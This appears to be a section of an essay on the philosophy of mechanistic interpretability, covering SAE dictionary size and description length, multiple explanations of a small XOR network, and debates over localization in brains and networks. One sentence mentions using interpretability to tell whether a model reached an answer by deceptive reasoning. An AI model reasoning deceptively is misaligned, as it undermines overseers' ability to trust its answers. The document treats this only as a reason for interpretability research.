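The numbered list would do well on two of these tests. It is stable, because every training run would produce the same entries, and interventions on it are selective, because removing an entry would affect only one text. But it fails on new inputs, which have no entries, and it saves no space, since each entry records a full set of activations. Stability and selective effects are therefore not enough to rule out an empty localization.

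Stability is still worth checking, because SAEs with different random starts give different results. Researchers may also find stability at a different level from the one they first examined. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent during training and across model sizes, although the components implementing it changed. In such cases the organization is more stable than the parts, which fits the retracing reading better than the new-parts reading.

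In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) put most weight on prediction in unfamiliar situations. Their example is CLIP, which classified an apple with a "phone" label stuck on it as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness, but it makes sense given that CLIP has neurons that respond to both pictures and written words. However, researchers seem to have found the mistake before they explained it. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit is a better example because they used it to predict that long lists would cause errors, and then found those errors.

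Interventions are most informative when researchers say beforehand what they think a part does. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation, then predicting when and where an intervention should have an effect and which quantities it should not change. They use zebra finches to show how skipping this step can mislead researchers. Temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' song immediately, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disturbs regions further along, so the immediate effect exaggerates what the silenced region contributes.

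### What a finer dictionary costs

Economy is the easiest of these standards to put into numbers. Ayonrinde and colleagues imagine sending a model's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the dictionary once, and then, for each token, lists which entries are active and how strongly. The length of each list in bits is at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

where L₀ is the number of active entries, D is the size of the dictionary and B is the number of bits used for each entry's strength. The term log₂ D is the number of yes-or-no answers needed to pick one entry out of D.

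Identifying one entry in a dictionary of 4,096 takes 12 bits, so identifying 20 active entries takes 240. In a dictionary of about 16 million, each entry takes 24 bits and all 20 take 480. If recording each entry's strength takes another 7 bits, the totals are 380 and 620. To match the small dictionary's total, the large one would have to describe the same activations equally well with about 12 entries instead of 20.

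Describing the dictionary also takes bits. An entry for GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers, or 5,376 bits at 7 bits per number. The small dictionary would then take about 22 million bits and the large one about 90 billion. Spread over a billion tokens, this adds 0.02 bits per token for the small dictionary and 90 for the large one. Over a trillion tokens, even the large dictionary adds only 0.09. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore neglect these bits when there is a lot of data. But a person who has to learn what 16 million entries mean can't spread that effort over a trillion tokens.

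They also compare three ways of describing GPT-2's activations, leaving out the cost of the dictionary.

| Description | Active entries | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The raw activations | 768 | None | 5,376 |
| A typical SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry for each possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | About 2,006 |

The last figure follows from their formula. They report 13,993, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. The SAE has the shortest description with either figure, but the comparison is biased in its favor because it captures only 93% of the variance, while the other two lose nothing.

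Economy also helps to decide when a large dictionary has divided features too finely. A sparsity penalty favors a separate entry for "blue square" whenever the two properties occur together at all. Description length favors it only if the combination is common enough. Suppose each property is present 10% of the time. The average number of bits needed to report whether something with probability p is present is

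H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Using one entry for "blue" and one for "square" takes 2 × H(0.1), or 0.938 bits. The alternative uses three entries, for blue things that are not squares, squares that are not blue, and blue squares. If the properties are independent, blue squares occur 1% of the time and the three entries need 0.954 bits, slightly more than the two entries. If blue squares occur 9% of the time, the three entries need 0.598 bits.

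Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method on images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different sizes to the same accuracy and calculated the description length of each. The widest and sparsest had entries that resembled whole digits from the data, much like the numbered list. The densest had entries for small fragments. The shortest description came from an SAE in between, whose entries looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This is encouraging because people would also describe digits by their strokes, but digits are a far simpler case than a language model.

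A short description still does not show that a network is nearly decomposable. Ayonrinde and colleagues require that people be able to understand each entry without considering the others, because a dictionary with D entries has roughly D² pairs to consider. An ordinary SAE meets this requirement in one respect, because it reconstructs activations by adding entries together. The rest of the model may still combine the entries in more complicated ways. Testing for this requires interventions, such as Ma and colleagues' removal of several entries at once.

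The shortest description may also include relations between parts. If an entry for "bird" can be active only when "animal" is, the message can omit the state of "bird" when there is no animal. This always makes it shorter than a message with two unrelated entries, one for birds and one for other animals. Minimizing description length can therefore favor some organization over a plain list of parts.

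### A small network with 45,543 explanations

Several explanations may meet even good standards. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

Of all the possible circuits in this network, 85 computed XOR perfectly when run without the rest of the network. An interpretation of a circuit treats each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and is consistent if the gates agree with the neurons' activations. Each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

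For example, suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so its activation is 0 if neither is true, 1 if one is true and 2 if both are. Someone who counts any activation above 0.5 as "true" will call it an OR gate, while someone who sets the cutoff at 1.5 will call it an AND gate. Both descriptions fit the data and are equally short.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry out its steps. XOR can be written as "one or the other, and not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These formulas give the same answers through different steps. They tested two algorithms by changing a step in each and making the corresponding change in the network. A match counted as perfect only if the algorithm and the network always gave the same output afterwards. They found 159 perfect matches, with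 some for each algorithm.

As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the method that starts with algorithms. The counts for the first method are too low, because the researchers examined only the sparser circuits. But training one network to compute several functions reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. A language model is far larger than these networks and also does far more, and nobody has shown which difference has the greater effect on the number of explanations.

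Some of the multiplicity is less troubling than it looks from the totals. If two neurons in a network do the same job, explanations that each mention a different one are both partly right, but Méloux and colleagues count them as incompatible. Running a circuit alone also shows only that it could do the task. Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, would probably eliminate many of the 85 circuits. And the neuron that adds its inputs can be accurately described as an adder. It looks ambiguous because the researchers allowed only true-or-false labels, which is like having to describe every step of fermentation as a fermentation.

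The matches that survived interventions are harder to dismiss. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can decide between them, and ask why one extra node should rule out an entirely different explanation. They suggest stricter rules, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's states, with a justification for anything left out. Until rules like these work, proponents of the new-parts reading can't promise that a better method will converge on one correct set of parts, though they can still hold that some sets are good and most are bad.

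### Whether complexity defeats localization

The philosophical dispute over localization began with brains, but its arguments also apply to artificial neural networks. Silberstein and Chemero argue that decomposition and localization define mechanistic explanation. They say some explanations in neuroscience use neither, relying instead on the shape of the whole network and how it changes over time. In an earlier version of the paper, they add that such explanations violate both "on any non-trivial construal", anticipating the reply that one could always redefine the parts. A follow-up to their paper turns that reply into a dilemma for defenders of mechanism, who can either admit that many complex systems are beyond mechanistic explanation or loosen their definition until nearly any causal explanation counts as mechanistic.

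The philosopher Daniel Burnston, in *Getting over Atomism*, thinks this argument shows that atomism fails for complex systems, but not that localization does. Atomism, as he defines it, requires researchers to state what a part does with little reference to the rest of the system, and to explain the whole in terms of those fixed functions. He thinks localization can still work because a part can have one function in one context and another function elsewhere. He counts a system as decomposable if researchers can say what each part does within a given context, and if different parts change their functions in different ways as the context changes.

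His main example is MT, an area of the visual cortex that neuroscientists had long described as representing motion. Later work found that it also represents depth, even when nothing moves, and that stimulating it electrically changes an animal's judgments of depth. A description of MT's function general enough to cover both motion and depth would also fit other visual areas.

Another response, when a brain area seems to do two jobs, is to look for two smaller areas within it that do one each. Burnston, borrowing a phrase from McCaffrey, calls this "subdivide-and-conquer". It is neuroscience's version of choosing new parts, and it sometimes works. Burnston thinks it fails for area MT because 94% of the cells there respond to both motion and depth, leaving no separate groups to find.

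Interpretability researchers can also subdivide a layer into directions instead of groups of neurons, which this argument doesn't account for. Two directions can involve exactly the same neurons and still carry different information, as in superposition. Subdividing a layer this way rescues localization if the directions pass tests like those above, and makes it trivial if they don't.

Burnston also describes how a context could select a function. In one experiment, people learned their way around a virtual town by driving passengers between stores, then answered questions about which stores were close together or which they had visited first. Much the same brain regions synchronized their activity in both tasks, but at 1 to 4 cycles per second for questions about place and 7 to 10 for questions about order. The experimenters also measured how central each region was to the network, a whole-network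 property of the kind that critics of localization cite. They used the result to propose that the most central region had the distinct job of coordinating the rhythm.

In *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems*, Burnston reports Silberstein's objection that mechanists can accept this much complexity only by weakening localization until they differ from their critics only in wording. Burnston replies that the two positions still differ in practice, because if localization holds, researchers should be able to find the mechanisms that recognize a context and reorganize the system to suit it. In interpretability, a possible example is the "opposite" features in Haiku, which seem to work by changing where attention heads attend. Nobody has found a corresponding mechanism that determines what enters the J-space.

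Bechtel's 2012 paper *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains* takes a position close to Burnston's. He describes the brain as a small-world network, which has dense local clusters and enough long-range connections for a signal to cross the network in a few steps. The clusters can specialize, but activity elsewhere keeps altering what they do. He therefore argues that researchers should treat a localization as a first approximation and revise it as they learn how other parts affect the one they are studying. Eventually, they would describe the parts with equations that include those influences.

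Brain regions are active even without a stimulus, while a transformer computes nothing until it receives an input. Interpretability researchers, unlike neuroscientists, have also had the exact equations from the start, because the weights supply them. But they lack a description short enough for people to understand, so a short description matters even more in interpretability than in neuroscience.

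### A neuron for cats and cars

These philosophers were not writing about InceptionV1's neuron for cat faces, cat legs and car fronts, but their views suggest different treatments of it.

| View | The cat-and-car neuron | A learned feature |
|---|---|---|
| Atomism | Not a proper part, because it has no single function | A proper part if it does the same thing in every context |
| Silberstein and Chemero | A reason to explain the network by its overall pattern | At risk of being a part only in a trivial sense |
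| Burnston | A part with one function in pictures of cats and another in pictures of cars | A part, even if its function varies with context |
| Bechtel | A part whose first description needs revising | The same, once researchers know what modifies it |

In one sense every neuron satisfies atomism, because its weights fix how it sums its inputs, and nothing elsewhere in the network changes those weights. This description is exact, but it doesn't specify whether the neuron represents a concept such as "cat". What the result contributes to the network's answer varies with context.

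Most interpretability researchers have responded to polysemantic neurons as atomists would, by looking for better parts. On Burnston's view, they might not have needed to. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, its function is clear enough in a picture that contains a cat and no car. Superposition works best when features rarely occur together, so in many pictures only one of a neuron's functions should matter. Arora and colleagues' results fit this view, since about a hundred ordinary neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement, whatever else those neurons do in other sentences.

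The approach fails for a picture with both a cat and a car, because the context does not select one function. It can also become trivial, because researchers can define a context for every input, just as they can define a part for every function. An attribution graph comes close to this, because it assigns functions to features for a single prompt. To avoid this problem, Burnston looks for changes in context that leave a function the same. For example, MT represents depth in both moving and still scenes, so researchers can expect it to do so in other scenes of either kind. A new context, like a new dictionary entry, is worth adding only if it helps researchers predict enough new cases.

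Another worry is that the context needed to explain a part may keep growing. If a part's function depends on the rest of the system, which depends on earlier events, an explanation might have to include everything. Burnston accepts that some systems could be like this and thinks experiments should settle whether they are. Such a system would be fully integrated, because a researcher would have no boundary at which to stop adding context.

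### Philosophers who write about interpretability

Kästner and Crook were among the first to apply the philosophy of mechanisms to this research in detail. They describe the work on curve detectors as a combination of decomposition, localization and recomposition. The recomposition was the handmade network, in which researchers rebuilt the mechanism to check that they had understood it. Kästner and Crook also value the mixture of evidence, because visualizations, photographs and drawn curves have different weaknesses. Some critics say that people lack the concepts to describe what networks do. Kästner and Crook reply that scientists often invent the concepts they need. This has some historical support, because biochemists did so when they began to think in terms of molecular groups.

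Rabiza (2026; preprint 2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, comes closer to defending the new-parts reading. The philosopher Kathleen Creel had doubted that a map of a network's parts would make the network understandable, because neurons are too small, simple and numerous. Rabiza answers that circuits and learned features are better candidates for parts than neurons, and that researchers can adjust how much detail an explanation contains by changing the number of features.

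Being able to choose the dictionary size is useful, but it weakens the claim that the features are the network's own parts. Changing a microscope's magnification doesn't change how many cells there are. Rabiza could reply that a mechanism has several levels, as an organ has cells and cells have molecules. For that reply to work, the features in a smaller dictionary would have to be made up of the features in a larger one. Feature splitting sometimes looks like this, but Leask and colleagues found features in large dictionaries that combined several features from a smaller one.

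*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without asking which level is real. Different ways of dividing a network may likewise suit different purposes. On this view, feature splitting is a problem only if one expects a single correct decomposition, and researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

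This is persuasive where two descriptions differ in detail or serve different aims, but it does less to resolve the XOR case. Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the aim and the kind of simplification the same, and still found conflicting explanations of which steps the network takes. They compare this to physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Interpretability researchers who only want to predict and control a model could accept such a conflict, but it is a problem for those who want to know whether a model reached an answer by deceptive reasoning, because that depends on which steps it took.

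Williams and colleagues also note that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the model, which philosophers call the vehicle, and for the property it represents, which they call the content. This distinction makes the new-parts reading more precise. When researchers moved from neurons to directions, they replaced the vehicles but mostly kept looking for the same contents, such as curves, sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. Biochemists, by contrast, mainly changed their idea of the steps. Researchers who change only the vehicles may still be looking for the wrong contents.

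### From selective cells to populations

Hu and colleagues make the closest historical comparison, though they compare interpretability with neuroscience rather than with Bechtel and Richardson's stages. In the 1960s and 1970s, neuroscientists found cells that responded selectively to edges or faces, and some proposed that such cells explained how the brain represents objects. Researchers later turned to populations, in which many cells carry information jointly, and then to how a population's activity changes over time and makes information available to other regions.

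Research on vision networks took a similar course. Researchers first found units that detected objects, then questioned whether those units mattered, and later showed through interventions that some did. Hu and colleagues recommend testing any choice of part against evidence from other levels. For instance, researchers who find a selective neuron should check whether the rest of the population can perform the same function without it.

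This history gives the new-parts reading less support than it first seems to, because the kind of explanation changed along with the object of study. With population codes, researchers gave up the idea that each cell has its own function, rather than simply assigning the old function to a larger part. Accounts of changing activity go further by making the order of events part of the explanation. Hu and colleagues think neuroscience progressed by dividing the broad question of how the brain recognizes objects into narrower ones about what information is present, how it is organized and what uses it.

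They also describe an experiment in which researchers kept the same parts and discovered how they were related. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, a region in each half of its brain shows activity that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced the region on one side, its activity was disturbed but quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Each side can maintain the plan and restore the other. The two regions are distinct parts, but a full account of either has to include the other. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in language models too, but it was usually partial and spread over many components.

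None of the works discussed here defends the retracing reading or the new-parts reading outright. Rabiza recommends new parts but does not claim that the field's history consists of repeated localizations, and Hu and colleagues describe a sequence but do not claim that it ends in an integrated system. Both readings, and any verdict between them, are inferences from the history. The most reasonable inference is that a new choice of parts only sometimes counts as localization. The case is good for Haiku's curve for counting characters, because the curve has a short description and interventions on it had the specific effects its label implies. The case is much weaker for a dictionary entry that appears in one training run and not in the next, however convincing its label.
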